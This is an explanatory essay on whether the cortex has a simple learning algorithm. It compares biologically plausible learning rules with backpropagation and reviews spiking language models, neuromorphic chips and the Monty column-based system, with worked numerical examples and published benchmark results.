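100 trillion × 36 bits = 3.6 × 10¹⁵ bits,

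or about 450 million megabytes. That is 600,000 times the size of the genome. If each neuron could connect only to 10,000 near neighbours, one choice would take about 13 bits, and the list would still fill more than 200,000 genomes.

The genome therefore can't contain the wiring as a list. But rules of growth can produce a great deal of innate wiring from very little information, so this doesn't show that most of the wiring comes from learning. A fruit fly's brain, for example, has about 139,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Listing those connections would take more than 100 megabytes, while the fly's genome holds about 45 megabytes. Yet the main connections are much the same from one fly to the next, and a fly can do a lot without being taught.

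In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024), Zador and colleagues compressed the weights of trained networks by several orders of magnitude and used the compressed version to set up new networks. The new networks sometimes performed almost as well as fully trained ones before they had any training of their own. Evolution could in principle have pretrained the cortex like this, even with a small genome.

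Byrnes has a better argument for learning, based on what he calls pattern separation. Some parts of the brain contain huge numbers of tiny neurons that seem to mix nearby inputs at random, which gives the next neurons many more patterns to learn from. If the mixing is random, the genome can't encode which cells will be useful, so the next neurons have to learn this. Genetically identical flies do differ in the wiring of their mixing cells. Byrnes says many areas of the cortex have such cells in layer 4, though he is less sure that their wiring is random in vertebrates. The argument applies only to circuits that depend on these cells.

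The genome's size doesn't show that the learning rule is simple either, since 750 megabytes of plain text is more than a thousand novels. And a small system can be very hard to understand. Byrnes considered and rejected the argument that a minicolumn, a proposed unit of about 100 neurons, is so small that people must be able to understand it. He used an example from mathematics about very simple computers that have five internal states, use only the symbols 0 and 1, and start with a blank memory. Some of these machines run forever and others stop. Although mathematicians had a complete description of every machine from the start, they took more than sixty years, until 2024, to prove that the longest any of them can run before it stops is 47,176,870 steps.

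### What the wiring maps have shown

If the rule can't be deduced from the genome, it may be hard to recover from the brain's wiring too, judging by the fruit fly. In 2024 the FlyWire project published the first complete wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain. Flies learn to link smells with rewards and punishments in a part of the brain called the mushroom body. The map shows where the learning rule operates there, including which neurons carry the smells and which carry the rewards, but scientists worked out the rule itself mostly by stimulating living neurons and watching synapses weaken.

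The MICrONS map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, published in 2025, covers about 200,000 cells and 523 million synapses. The researchers had also recorded the activity of some 75,000 of the neurons while the mouse watched films. They found that neurons with similar responses are more likely to connect, even when they are in different layers or areas, as we would expect if neurons that fire together wire together. But the team also trained an artificial network on a simple classification task, and it developed the same tendency. Since more than one learning rule can produce this pattern, we can't tell from it which rule the cortex uses.

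An earlier, smaller map from the same programme gives a more specific clue. Sometimes one neuron makes two synapses onto the same partner. Both synapses are exposed to the same activity in the two neurons, so a learning rule that depends only on that activity should make them equally strong. Sven Dorkenwald and colleagues (2022) found that the synapses fell roughly into two size groups, large and small. Synapses with the same partners usually belonged to the same group, but within a group their sizes varied independently. The rule may therefore switch synapses between two states, while other processes or chance make the finer adjustments. Many proposed rules could do that, and nobody has yet derived a complete learning algorithm from a wiring map.

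Watching synapses during learning has been more informative, and it suggests that the cortex learns by several rules. In 2025 William Wright and colleagues studied neurons in the motor cortex of mice that were learning a movement. Synapses on the neurons' upper branches grew stronger when they were active together with their neighbours, while those on the lower branches grew stronger when they were active as the whole neuron fired. When the researchers stopped the neurons from firing, only the lower synapses lost much of their strengthening. A single cell can therefore follow at least two rules at once. A programmer could still copy two rules, but researchers have tested very few kinds of cell this way and could find more rules.

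### Why the rule might be simple

Byrnes expects a simple rule mainly because people can learn so much. The same brain can learn to put on a shoe and to do quantum mechanics, although none of our ancestors needed quantum mechanics. He thinks a rule that works for both must rely on very general facts, such as that things often consist of other things and that patterns tend to recur. A collection of special tricks for life on the savannah would not have enabled people to learn quantum mechanics. He also doubts that all of the brain's large-scale layout is necessary, because some infants recover fully from brain damage.

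LLMs learn grammar and a great deal about the world using a learning rule that people can write down. That makes Byrnes's view more believable, but it isn't direct evidence about the cortex, which learns from far less language. The cortex's general ability might also come from dozens of fairly general methods rather than one. Even if each were simple enough to understand, finding them all could take much longer than finding one.

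A more radical objection is that the brain doesn't run an algorithm at all. The neuroscientist Romain Brette argues that a computer is a machine somebody can program, and that nobody programs a brain, so it is only a metaphor to say that evolution or learning does. On this view, researchers may be imposing "the cortical algorithm" on a living organ that works together with a body, its hormones and its surroundings.

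This objection is less damaging to the project than it sounds. Meteorologists can simulate the weather, even though it doesn't run an algorithm either. An engineer who wants to copy cortical learning needs an accurate description of how synapses change, whether or not the brain contains a program in any deeper sense. Byrnes says in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* that if the body matters, engineers can give the machine a robot or virtual body and simulate hormones too. He also mentions Christopher Nolan (1965–2009), an Irishman who was quadriplegic all his life and became an acclaimed author and poet.

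The objection would matter if no description much simpler than the biology worked. Engineers would then have to simulate the cells and their chemistry in detail, which would be closer to whole brain emulation than to brain-like AGI.

### Observations that would settle it

Researchers could test uniformity by repeating Wright's experiment in visual, auditory and frontal cortex and trying to predict the changes with one set of rules. Mountcastle would be largely right if the same rules worked in every area with only their settings changed. If each area needed its own rule, anyone copying the cortex would have to study the areas one by one.

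The best test of learning from scratch would be to silence a newborn animal's cortex while the animal did something useful that it could not have learned, even in the womb. Byrnes predicts that the behaviour would continue. If it stopped, and researchers could rule out that losing the cortex had simply disrupted the brainstem, he would be wrong about that part of the cortex.

Only finding a simple cortical algorithm could settle whether one exists. If someone wrote a short program that matched how synapses change throughout the cortex, and the program learned new subjects as people do, nobody could reasonably deny that the rule was simple. Decades of failure would make a simple rule less likely but couldn't rule out a short one that nobody had thought of.

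## How well brain-like learning rules work

Nobody knows the cortex's learning rule, but researchers have invented several that living neurons might be able to follow, and have tested them against backpropagation on the same tasks. If one of them trained networks far better than backpropagation does, that would suggest the brain has something AI lacks. None has done so on a large task. The best now perform almost as well as backpropagation, mostly by calculating nearly the same thing.

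### Why backpropagation looks impossible in the brain

The biologist Francis Crick questioned in 1989 whether brains could use backpropagation. Part of the difficulty is the weight transport problem. A return path for the error would have to match the strengths of the forward synapses, even as those strengths changed.

The error also has to travel through an artificial network without changing the activity of its units. A weight in the first layer changes according to a mistake at the output, perhaps dozens of layers away. Bartunov, Santoro and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures*, point out that no known feedback in the brain leaves activity unchanged in this way. When one neuron signals another, it affects how the other fires.

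Timing is another problem. The network has to finish its forward pass and store every unit's activity before it runs backwards, and no layer can learn until the error has come back through all the later ones. Bartunov and colleagues knew of no evidence that straightforwardly supports such separate phases in the brain. Al Mubasher and Awad (2026), in *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, add that real neurons fire in pulses, which have no well-defined slope for backpropagation to use. Most of the rules below use ordinary artificial units and so do not address the problem of pulses.

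### The main alternatives

A chain of two weights shows how the rules differ. The input is 1, the first weight is 2 and the second is 0.5, so the middle unit's activity is 2 and the output is 1. The target is 2, so the output is too low by 1.

Backpropagation changes each weight in proportion to the error that reaches its far end, multiplied by the signal that entered it. For the second weight that is 1 × 2 = 2. For the first, the error comes back through the second weight and shrinks to 0.5, so the change is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. (This scores the mistake as half the squared gap, which removes a factor of 2.)

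Feedback alignment, which Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues published in 2016, sends the error back through fixed random weights instead:

- Backpropagation: error at a layer = forward weights in reverse × error at the next layer
- Feedback alignment: error at a layer = fixed random weights × error at the next layer

In both cases, the network then multiplies the result by the slope of each unit's response, which is 1 in this chain. If the random return weight is 0.3, the two changes are 0.3 and 2. The first weight still moves the right way, but more slowly. With a return weight of −0.3, it would at first move the wrong way. Larger networks can often still learn, because the forward weights gradually adapt until the random return path carries useful corrections. A variant called direct feedback alignment sends the output error straight to each layer through its own set of random weights, so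 the layers don't have to wait for one another.

Predictive coding began as a theory of how the visual cortex works. Each layer predicts the activity of the next, and the network has an "energy" that measures how wrong the predictions are:

energy = ½ × the sum of (activity − predicted activity)²

Learning in the chain takes three steps:

1. Hold the input at 1 and the output at its target, 2.
2. Let the middle unit settle at whatever activity, *h*, makes the energy smallest. The first weight predicts that *h* is 2, and the second predicts that the output is 0.5*h*, so the energy is ½(*h* − 2)² + ½(2 − 0.5*h*)². This is smallest where *h* − 2 = 0.5 × (2 − 0.5*h*), which gives *h* = 2.4.
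3. Change each weight in proportion to the prediction error at its far end times the activity at its near end. The errors are now 0.4 and 0.8, so the changes are 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 and 0.8 × 2.4 = 1.92.

Step 3 uses only information available at each weight's two ends, and the error spreads by changing the activity of real units. But predictive coding does not fully eliminate weight transport. The 0.5 in front of the bracket in step 2 is the second weight used in reverse, so the return connection must have the right strength. A return synapse might learn that strength, since it is exposed to the same error and activity as the forward synapse.

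Equilibrium propagation, which Benjamin Scellier and Yoshua Bengio introduced in 2017, pulls the output gently towards the target instead of fixing it there. It works in any network that settles into a state of low energy:

total energy = energy + β × cost

The cost measures the mistake at the output, and β is the strength of the pull. In the most accurate version, the network settles once with a small positive β and once with an equal negative β, which pushes the output away from the target. The change in each weight is

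change = −(slope of the energy at +β − slope of the energy at −β) ÷ 2β

where "slope" means how fast the energy would rise with that weight. If the chain uses the predictive coding energy and β is 0.1, the middle unit settles at about 2.04 and then at 1.94. The changes come out at 0.51 and 2.02, almost the same as with backpropagation, and a weaker pull brings them closer still. A very strong pull would hold the output at 2 and put the middle unit back at 2.4.

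Geoffrey Hinton's forward-forward method (2022) has no return path between layers. It makes one forward pass with real data and another with fake data. Each layer has a "goodness", usually the sum of its squared activities, and learns on its own to make this high for real data and low for fake data. *Adaptive Multi-Scale Goodness Aggregation for Forward-Forward Learning* (2026) gives the formula as

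probability that the data are real = σ(goodness − threshold)

where σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Suppose the threshold is 4. A layer with activities of 1, 2 and 0.5 has a goodness of 5.25 and a probability of 78%. If the activities are 1, 1 and 0.5, the goodness is 2.25 and the probability is 15%. To teach a network to recognise digits, Hinton wrote a label into each picture, so that a picture with the right label was real and one with a wrong label was fake. The chain has no counterpart to this, because its task is to hit a target number.

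### The first test on large images

Bartunov and colleagues were the first to try rules of this kind on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories. They tested feedback alignment and several versions of target propagation, in which the network learns to run each layer approximately backwards and uses this to compute a target output for each layer. In the chain, the second weight halves its input, so running it backwards would turn an output target of 2 into a target of 4 for the middle unit.

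The team also made the networks themselves more like brains. Neurons have no known way to share weights as units in a convolutional network do, so each unit received signals from a small patch but had its own weights.

All the rules did fairly well on MNIST (small handwritten digits), and some came close to backpropagation on CIFAR-10 (tiny colour photographs in ten categories). On ImageNet, they did far worse than backpropagation. An eight-layer network trained with backpropagation classified 28.6% of the test photographs correctly, compared with 6.9% for feedback alignment and 1.7% for the best version of target propagation. Guessing would get 0.1%. Direct feedback alignment needed so many return weights that it ran out of memory.

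Even backpropagation scored poorly here, because of the ban on shared weights. Engineers had also spent years finding designs and settings that suit backpropagation, and Bartunov and colleagues thought it was too early to conclude that the other rules could never work. But they had good reason to take the failure seriously. The brain's learning rule must be powerful, because people learn difficult things that evolution never prepared them for. A rule that can't learn to sort photographs is probably not the one the brain uses, unless the brain adds a great deal to it.

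### Better return weights

Much of the gap on ImageNet came from the random return weights. According to Al Mubasher and Awad's summary, *Biologically-plausible learning algorithms can scale to large datasets* (2018) found that giving each return weight the same sign as the corresponding forward weight, without copying its size, brought networks within a few percentage points of backpropagation.

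In 2019 Mohamed Akrout and colleagues went further by training the return weights too. One of their methods, named after John Kolen and Jordan Pollack, makes the same change to a forward weight and its return partner, and also shrinks both slightly at every step. Since the changes are identical, they don't affect the gap between the two weights, and the shrinking steadily reduces it. If a forward weight of 0.5 has a return partner of 0.3, and both shrink by 1% per step, the gap of 0.2 falls to about 0.01 after 300 steps, whatever the network learns in the meantime. ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network, got 76.1% right on ImageNet with this method, 76.6% with another called the weight mirror, and 77.1% with backpropagation.

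Weight transport is therefore no longer a strong reason to think the brain can't do something like backpropagation. The other two objections still apply to these methods, because they send the error through a separate channel and in a separate phase.

Direct feedback alignment has also improved. Lin, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Nonlinear Direct Feedback Alignment for Scalable Backpropagation-Free Training*, replaced the fixed return weights with small helper networks. Each helper learns to predict the right answer from one layer's activity, and the method uses the helper's slopes to turn the output error into a correction for that layer. A small image transformer trained this way scored 66.3% on ImageNet, compared with 0.7% for plain direct feedback alignment and 73.6% for backpropagation.

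But Lin and colleagues divided the transformer into only three blocks and used ordinary backpropagation inside each one. Finer divisions reduced accuracy. On CIFAR-100, a set of tiny photographs in 100 categories, a 32-layer network scored 55.4% when they split it into four blocks and 50.5% when they split it into sixteen, compared with 68.0% when they used backpropagation through the whole network.

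### Settling before learning

These methods are all attempts to approximate backpropagation more closely. Song, Millidge and colleagues (2024), in *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation*, think the brain does something different and better. In what they call "prospective configuration", the network first settles into the activity it should have had, then changes its weights to make that activity more likely next time. In the predictive coding example, the middle unit of the chain moved from 2 to 2.4 before any weight changed.

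Their example is a bear that expects to hear water and smell salmon whenever it sees a river. One day it smells the salmon but hears nothing, perhaps because of an ear injury. It should stop expecting the sound but keep expecting the smell. Suppose one middle unit connects the sight of the river to both expectations, and all three weights are 1. The target is 0 for the sound and 1 for the smell.

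Backpropagation reduces the weight into the middle unit and the weight from there to the sound. With a learning rate of 0.1, the expected sound falls from 1 to 0.81, but the expected smell also falls, to 0.90, because it depends on the same middle unit. With predictive coding, the middle unit first settles at two thirds. The smell is then stronger than predicted, so the weight from the middle unit to the smell increases, which offsets most of the loss. The expected sound falls to 0.92 and the expected smell only to 0.99. For the same drop in the expected sound, backpropagation wrongly lowers the expected smell by more than three times as much as predictive coding does.

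Song and colleagues found that this reduced interference sped up learning in a 15-layer image network, and that the advantage grew with depth. Predictive coding also did better when the network had to update after every example, learn several tasks in turn or work with little data. Animals face all these conditions, and LLMs handle some of them badly. The tests used small networks and standard small problems. If the advantage carried over to large networks, it could give AI developers a strong reason to copy the brain.

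Predictive coding has been hard to scale up. In *μPC*, Innocenti, Achour and Buckley (2025) identified two causes. First, networks settle more slowly as they get wider and deeper, because the energy comes to resemble a long, narrow valley in which small downhill steps make little progress towards the lowest point. Second, signals fade or explode as they pass through many layers. If each of 128 layers weakened the signal by a tenth, only about a millionth would be left, and if each strengthened it by a tenth, it would grow about 200,000-fold.

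They fixed the second problem by scaling down what each layer adds to the signal, by a factor of roughly 256 in a network of 128 layers with 512 units each. This let them reliably train networks that deep with a local rule for the first time. The networks reached about 98% on MNIST and 89% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes. This was a record for depth, but the tasks are easy enough for much shallower networks. Settling was still slow, taking as many steps for each batch of examples as the network had hidden layers.

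### The best results of 2026

Kerjan, Høier and Scellier (2026), in *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation*, combined the energy from predictive coding with the gentle pull from equilibrium propagation to train a ten-layer convolutional network on full-size ImageNet photographs. Its first guess was right for 66.2% of the photographs, compared with 67.7% for the same network trained with backpropagation. The right answer was among its first five guesses for 86.8%, compared with 87.8% with backpropagation. The network trained with the combined method was more accurate than the convolutional network that won the 2012 image-recognition contest.

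Their best version has to compare two settled states, which is hard to imagine in a brain. A version that needs only one settled state, and randomly either pulls the output towards the target or pushes it away, did almost as well, at 65.3%.

In *PotentialEP* (October 2026), Gower used equilibrium propagation to train a network that generates pictures like those in CIFAR-10. The network scored 3.64 on the usual measure of how far the statistics of generated pictures differ from those of real ones, where lower is better. A version trained with backpropagation scored 3.54. Equilibrium propagation's weight changes pointed in almost exactly the same direction as backpropagation's, with a similarity of 0.9998, where 1 is identical.

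Forward-forward learning is further behind. *Adaptive Spatial Goodness Encoding* (Gong, Staszewski and Xu, 2025) was the first to make it work on ImageNet, with 51.6% accuracy. *Covariance-Aware Goodness for Scalable Forward-Forward Learning* (Jiang, Al-Hashimi and Xu, 2026) extended it to 16 layers and reached 73.0% on a version of ImageNet with only 100 categories. Letting errors travel backwards inside blocks of layers raised this to 84.0%, within 3.6 points of backpropagation.

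The table gives the hardest image-recognition task on which each rule has a published score here.

| Rule | Network and task | Correct | With backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback alignment, random return weights | 8 layers, ImageNet (Bartunov and colleagues) | 6.9% | 28.6% |
| Feedback alignment, learned return weights | 50 layers, ImageNet (Al Mubasher and Awad) | 76.6% | 77.1% |
| Direct feedback alignment with helper networks | Small transformer in three blocks, ImageNet (Lin and colleagues) | 66.3% | 73.6% |
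| Target propagation | 8 layers, ImageNet (Bartunov and colleagues) | 1.7% | 28.6% |
| Predictive coding, without the gentle pull | About 15 layers, 200 categories of small photographs (Kerjan and colleagues) | 55.3% | Somewhat higher |
| Equilibrium propagation in a predictive coding network | 10 layers, ImageNet (Kerjan and colleagues) | 66.2% | 67.7% |
| Forward-forward | Convolutional network, ImageNet (Gong and colleagues) | 51.6% | 76.2%, in a different network |

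ResNet-50, one of the largest of these networks, has about 25 million weights. An LLM with 100 billion weights is 4,000 times larger. Al Mubasher and Awad found no brain-like rule that had trained a language model on the scale of the GPT series.

Classifying photographs is also easier than much of what a brain has to learn, because the network gets immediate feedback on each answer. An animal may not learn the result of an action until much later. A rule called e-prop handles this delay by keeping a fading trace of recent activity at every synapse. When an error signal arrives later, it combines with the trace to change the synapse's strength. Networks trained with e-prop have learned to recognise speech sounds and play two Atari games, though not as well as networks trained with backpropagation through time.

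### Does the brain approximate backpropagation?

Lillicrap, Hinton and colleagues argued in 2020 that the cortex probably approximates backpropagation, the method artificial networks use to learn from errors. They suggested that feedback connections in the cortex change the activity of neurons, and that each synapse can use the size of the change as an error signal, without a separate channel. Because following the gradient, the direction in which the error falls fastest, works very well in artificial networks, they also expected evolution to favour "getting as close as possible to computing the gradients" (quoted in Yuan, 2020, *New Hinton Nature Paper Revisits Backpropagation*). If they are right, AI already has the main ingredient of cortical learning. A theory of the cortex might still help with wiring, memory or rewards, but it would not give developers a much better way to correct errors.

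The scaling results fit this view. Learned return weights work far better than random ones, and the rule that has scaled predictive coding furthest turns into backpropagation as the pull gets weaker. Forward-forward learning, which isn't designed to follow the overall gradient, hasn't scaled as well.

But the tests give backpropagation an advantage. Engineers chose the designs because they work well with it, and Al Mubasher and Awad point out that today's AI chips suit it too. A rule that works well in living tissue might therefore do poorly in these tests. Showing that neurons could approximate backpropagation also doesn't prove that they do.

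Song and colleagues deny that the brain approximates backpropagation. They note that people need far fewer examples than backpropagation does, and that new learning interferes less with what people already know. In their view, networks of this kind imitate backpropagation only when researchers make the pull on the output extremely weak or brief.

Kerjan and colleagues compared pulling a network's output gently toward the target with moving it part of the way there and holding it in place. The two methods did about equally well on CIFAR-100, but the best gentle-pull version was clearly better on shrunken ImageNet images. This is some evidence against the idea that departing from backpropagation helps. However, much of the gain came from a better loss function, which the other method can't use. Kerjan and colleagues also trained on batches of examples, while Song and colleagues claim an advantage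 mainly for learning from one experience at a time, a claim nobody has tested on a large network.

Comparisons with brain scans don't settle the matter either. *Supervised Training Rapidly Degrades Early Visual Cortex Alignment* (2026) found that training made networks less like the primary visual cortex under every rule tested, and that backpropagation reduced the similarity most. But *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) reports that an untrained network matched that area better than one trained by backpropagation, so the local rules' closer match tells us little about how the cortex learns.

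The two views are partly compatible. Synapses on the upper and lower branches of a single neuron in mouse motor cortex follow different rules, and none of the methods in the table includes such a difference. The combined effect of these rules might still be close to a gradient, in which case the brain would approximate backpropagation even though its actual rule is unknown. The pace of AI depends more on whether that rule learns much more from each example, and the only support for that among these tests comes from small networks.

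Experiments on living cortex could help decide between the two. *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* describes a model circuit that learns continuously, without separate phases, and has an adjustable setting for how strongly errors change the activity of neurons. A weak setting makes it behave like backpropagation, and a strong one makes it learn from targets. In the two-weight chain, the middle unit would stay near 2 while the weights change under the weak setting, but move to 2.4 before they change under the strong one. Researchers could look for a similar shift in the activity of an animal's neurons after it makes a mistake and before its synapses change.

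## Spiking networks, neuromorphic chips and column-based systems

Engineers can copy parts of the brain without knowing how it learns. Some build networks whose units fire in pulses, or chips with circuits that act like neurons. Others copy the brain's layout, with modules that stand in for cortical columns or for fast and slow brain areas. Most of these networks still learn by backpropagation. The best way to judge a copied feature is to compare a system that has it with an ordinary one of about the same size.

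### How a spiking neuron works

An ordinary artificial unit passes on a number, such as 0.7. A spiking neuron sends either a pulse or nothing, and it carries some electrical charge over from one moment to the next. In the usual model, the "leaky integrate-and-fire" neuron, the charge changes at each step like this:

new charge = λ × old charge + input − (threshold, if the neuron has just fired)

The neuron fires whenever its charge reaches the threshold. λ is the fraction of the old charge that remains, and the rest leaks away.

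Suppose λ is 0.5, the threshold is 1 and the input is a steady 0.6. The charge rises from 0.6 to 0.9 to 1.05, so the neuron fires at the third step. Its charge then drops to about 0.13 and builds up again until it fires at the seventh step. With a steady input of 0.4 it never fires, because the charge levels off at 0.8, where the leak cancels the input.

Spiking neurons are hard to train. Backpropagation depends on how much a neuron's output would change if its charge rose slightly. If the charge rises from 0.90 to 0.91 without reaching the threshold, the output doesn't change. The slope is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where the output jumps and the slope is undefined. Backpropagation multiplies the error by this slope, so a slope of zero leaves no signal for correcting the earlier weights.

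The standard workaround is a smoothed or "surrogate" gradient. The network runs forwards with real pulses, but the training program calculates corrections backwards as if each neuron's output rose gradually. For example, if the threshold is 1, the slope might be 1 minus the distance from the threshold. A neuron with a charge of 0.9 then gets a slope of 0.9, and one with a charge of 0.2 gets 0.2, so training mostly adjusts the neurons that nearly fired. These corrections are only approximate. The charge at each step also depends on the step before, so a graphics processor (GPU), which is fast because it does many calculations at once, has to work through the steps in order.

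Early spiking language models did poorly. *Winner-Take-All Spiking Transformer for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that SpikeBERT, a 2023 model, scored 59.7% on GLUE, a standard set of language tests. That was nearly 20% below competitive non-spiking models, although SpikeBERT was trained with a non-spiking model, BERT, as its teacher.

### Converting a finished language model

In *SpikingBrain*, Pan, Feng and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese Academy of Sciences avoided most of the training problem by starting with a working LLM. They used Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion weights that Alibaba had trained on 18 trillion tokens. They changed its design and trained the result on another 150 billion tokens, less than 1% as many.

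The first change was to attention, because comparing every token with all earlier ones becomes very slow in long texts. In SpikingBrain-7B, half of the attention layers cover only about the last 4,000 tokens, and the other half keep a fixed-size running summary. Pan and colleagues compare this summary to human memory.

The second change turned the numbers passed between layers into pulses. The program sets a threshold based on the average size of the numbers, divides each number by it and rounds the result. If the threshold is 0.5, 1.6 becomes 3 pulses. The program can instead write the 3 in binary and send one pulse worth 1 and another worth 2. A suitable chip could then add up weights when pulses arrive instead of multiplying.

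Pan and colleagues kept little of the biological neuron. They removed the leak because it made training unstable, and during training they replaced the sequence of pulses with a single rounding step. Rounding has no useful slope for training to follow, so they passed the error backwards as if the rounding had not happened. Fitting the pulses for the 7-billion-weight model took about an hour and a half on one GPU.

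SpikingBrain-7B scored 65.8% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 74.2% for the model it came from. This version did not yet use pulses, so the loss came from the new attention and the retraining. Adding pulses and storing the weights less precisely lowered the average score on seven tests from 70.0% to 68.8%. A larger version has 76 billion weights and uses about 12 billion of them for any one token. It scored 73.6% on MMLU, slightly below the original 7-billion-weight model's 75.3% in the same comparison.

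The main gain was speed on long texts, which came from the new attention mechanism rather than the pulses. With an input of a million tokens, SpikingBrain-7B began its answer 26.5 times faster than Qwen2.5-7B. Pan and colleagues estimate that it would be more than 100 times faster at four million tokens, though they had to extrapolate Qwen2.5-7B's time.

The pulses should save energy, but so far the saving is only theoretical. Pan and colleagues counted an average of 1.13 pulses per number and assumed that one addition uses 0.03 picojoules, so the pulses would use 0.034 picojoules to replace one multiplication and addition. A common 16-bit format uses 1.5 picojoules for the same step, which makes the saving 97.7%. The saving is 85.2% compared with 8-bit whole numbers, which many ordinary chips can also use. These figures assume idealised hardware and cover only the arithmetic. A chip also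 uses energy to fetch weights from memory, and it could skip that step only for the 18.4% of channels that sent no pulses.

### The second SpikingBrain

*SpikingBrain2.0* took less compute to make than its predecessor and is closer to the model it was converted from. Pan, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) started with Alibaba's Qwen3-4B and needed only 14 billion tokens of continued training, followed by training on example answers. The whole conversion took about 4,700 hours of GPU time. They tested which layers were most impaired by a simplified form of attention and gave those layers a more exact one.

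The table compares SpikingBrain2.0 with the matching version of Qwen3-4B at each stage of training, before the conversion to pulses.

| Test | SpikingBrain2.0 | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 69.0% | 73.1% |
| Finding information in long texts (RULER) | 50.9% | 62.3% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 68.8% | 81.0% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 71.3% | 86.6% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 43.3% | 73.3% |

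The losses are modest in general knowledge but severe in hard mathematics. Pan and colleagues attribute them mainly to the small amount and limited quality of their training data. More training did help, as the mathematics score had been only 23.3% before further training on practice problems, which used a stronger Qwen model as the teacher.

With four million tokens of input, SpikingBrain2.0 began to answer after 46 seconds, while Qwen3-4B took 471 seconds on the same number of GPUs. In another set-up, with 128,000 tokens of input, SpikingBrain2.0 again started sooner but then took 9 milliseconds to write each token, compared with 6.3 for Qwen3-4B. Its speed advantage therefore depends on the length of the text.

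Pulses lowered the average score by 0.69%, while an 8-bit format designed for ordinary GPUs lowered it by 0.24% and also sped up the model on real hardware. For the pulses, Pan and colleagues simulated a chip circuit that was 70.6% smaller than an 8-bit equivalent and used 46.5% less power at the same clock speed. But the circuit takes in each number over several steps, and if it needs longer to finish a calculation, it could lose some or all of the energy saving. The published comparison doesn't include energy per answer.

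### What the chips can do

Most processors keep data in a separate memory and spend much of their time and energy moving it back and forth. Designers of neuromorphic chips put memory next to the circuits that use it, as synapses sit on the neurons they affect. Many of these chips also save energy by leaving a circuit idle until a pulse arrives.

Intel's Loihi 2 chip can hold up to a million spiking neurons. In 2024 Intel combined 1,152 of these chips in Hala Point, a machine about the size of a microwave oven that supports up to 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses and draws at most 2,600 watts. Sandia National Laboratories uses it for research on scientific computing. In 2025 Steven Abreu and colleagues ran a language model with 370 million weights on Loihi 2, after replacing the model's matrix multiplications with simpler operations that suit the chip. Their early results suggested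 that it could run up to three times as fast as transformers on a small GPU, using half the energy.

Researchers in Dresden and Manchester developed SpiNNaker2, a more flexible system. Each chip has 152 small general-purpose processors, and software determines what kind of neuron they simulate, or whether they simulate neurons at all. Sandia also has a SpiNNaker2 machine, which can simulate 150 to 180 million neurons. Leipzig University ordered a larger one in 2025 to search for drugs, which requires many small calculations in parallel but not a brain-like system.

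Darwin Monkey, built at Zhejiang University, was China's largest neuromorphic machine of 2025. It links 960 Darwin 3 chips, has more than 2 billion neurons and 100 billion synapses, and draws about 2,000 watts. Its builders have used it to simulate animal brains and to run a model from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, so its best-known demonstration of reasoning relied on an LLM.

IBM's NorthPole chip (2023) runs ordinary neural networks at low precision, not spiking ones. The main idea its designers took from the brain was to keep memory and processing together. On the image network ResNet-50, it classified 25 times as many pictures per unit of energy as a GPU made with comparable manufacturing technology. In 2024 IBM ran a language model with 3 billion weights across 16 NorthPole cards and produced each token in under a millisecond. A network has to fit in the chips' own memory, so larger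 models need many more cards.

### Why neuron counts mislead

Intel has compared Hala Point's neuron count to an owl brain's, and Zhejiang University has compared Darwin Monkey to a macaque. Neither machine can do what the animal does. Neuron count measures capacity, like the size of a computer's memory, and is the same whether the connection strengths were learned over years or set at random.

The neurons aren't equivalent either. Hala Point has about 111 synapses per neuron, while Mahon's figure for one region of the human cortex is about 4,850. A simple spiking neuron keeps one running total of its inputs, but a cortical neuron has branches that can respond separately and, in mice at least, follow different learning rules.

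Neuron count is a poor guide to intelligence, even in living animals. An African elephant has about 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a person, but nearly all of them are in its cerebellum. A neuromorphic machine with 86 billion neurons would match the human total, but its builders would still have to work out how to connect and train them.

### Could unusual chips bring AGI sooner?

Rager and Webster examined the safety of nanowire networks, a more exotic kind of hardware. To make one, a researcher lets a drop of liquid full of tiny wires settle on an insulating surface. The wires land at random, so each device is different. Electrical signals change how well the junctions between the wires conduct, so the network's connections can change with experience, somewhat as a brain's do.

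Rager's summary, *Safety of self-assembled neuromorphic hardware*, concludes that advanced AI is less likely to emerge from nanowire devices than from conventional hardware. Companies have invested heavily in conventional chips, and nanowire devices are still hard to manufacture. No one yet knew how to train a nanowire network purely by changing its wires and junctions, and existing networks had mostly short-term memory. Rager and Webster expected people to train such devices using an ordinary digital computer, then use them for low-power jobs outside data centres.

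They wrote this around the end of 2022, and their conclusion covers only nanowires, not all neuromorphic chips. They said they would worry more if researchers gave the networks long-term memory or learned to control how the connections change. Cheap kits would be another warning sign. Chip factories need clean rooms and very precise machinery, but hobbyists might be able to make nanowire devices. Governments would find that much harder to monitor.

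The devices could also be hard to inspect. A nanowire device, for example, stores what it has learned in a random tangle of metal rather than in digital weights that a researcher can read. Rager and Webster found just one paragraph about misaligned AI in a 97-page review of neuromorphic computing. They recommended paying hardware researchers to work on safety, because those researchers already understand the devices.

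More efficient chips could still matter if somebody finds the cortical algorithm, because they would make it cheaper to run. But Byrnes thinks one gaming graphics card would be enough to run it, so he sees the missing algorithm as the obstacle, rather than the hardware.

### Monty and its columns

The Thousand Brains Project copies the cortex at a higher level. Its software, Monty, consists of learning modules that each do what Hawkins proposes a cortical column does, including voting. *The Thousand Brains Project* (2024) describes a common format for the modules' messages, so that a touch module could communicate with a sight module.

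Monty leaves out most of the biology, including spiking neurons and dendrites. It also stores locations as ordinary three-dimensional coordinates instead of using grid cells, a choice Byrnes thought a sensible programmer would make. Monty therefore tests Hawkins's ideas about objects and movement, but not his account of how neurons work.

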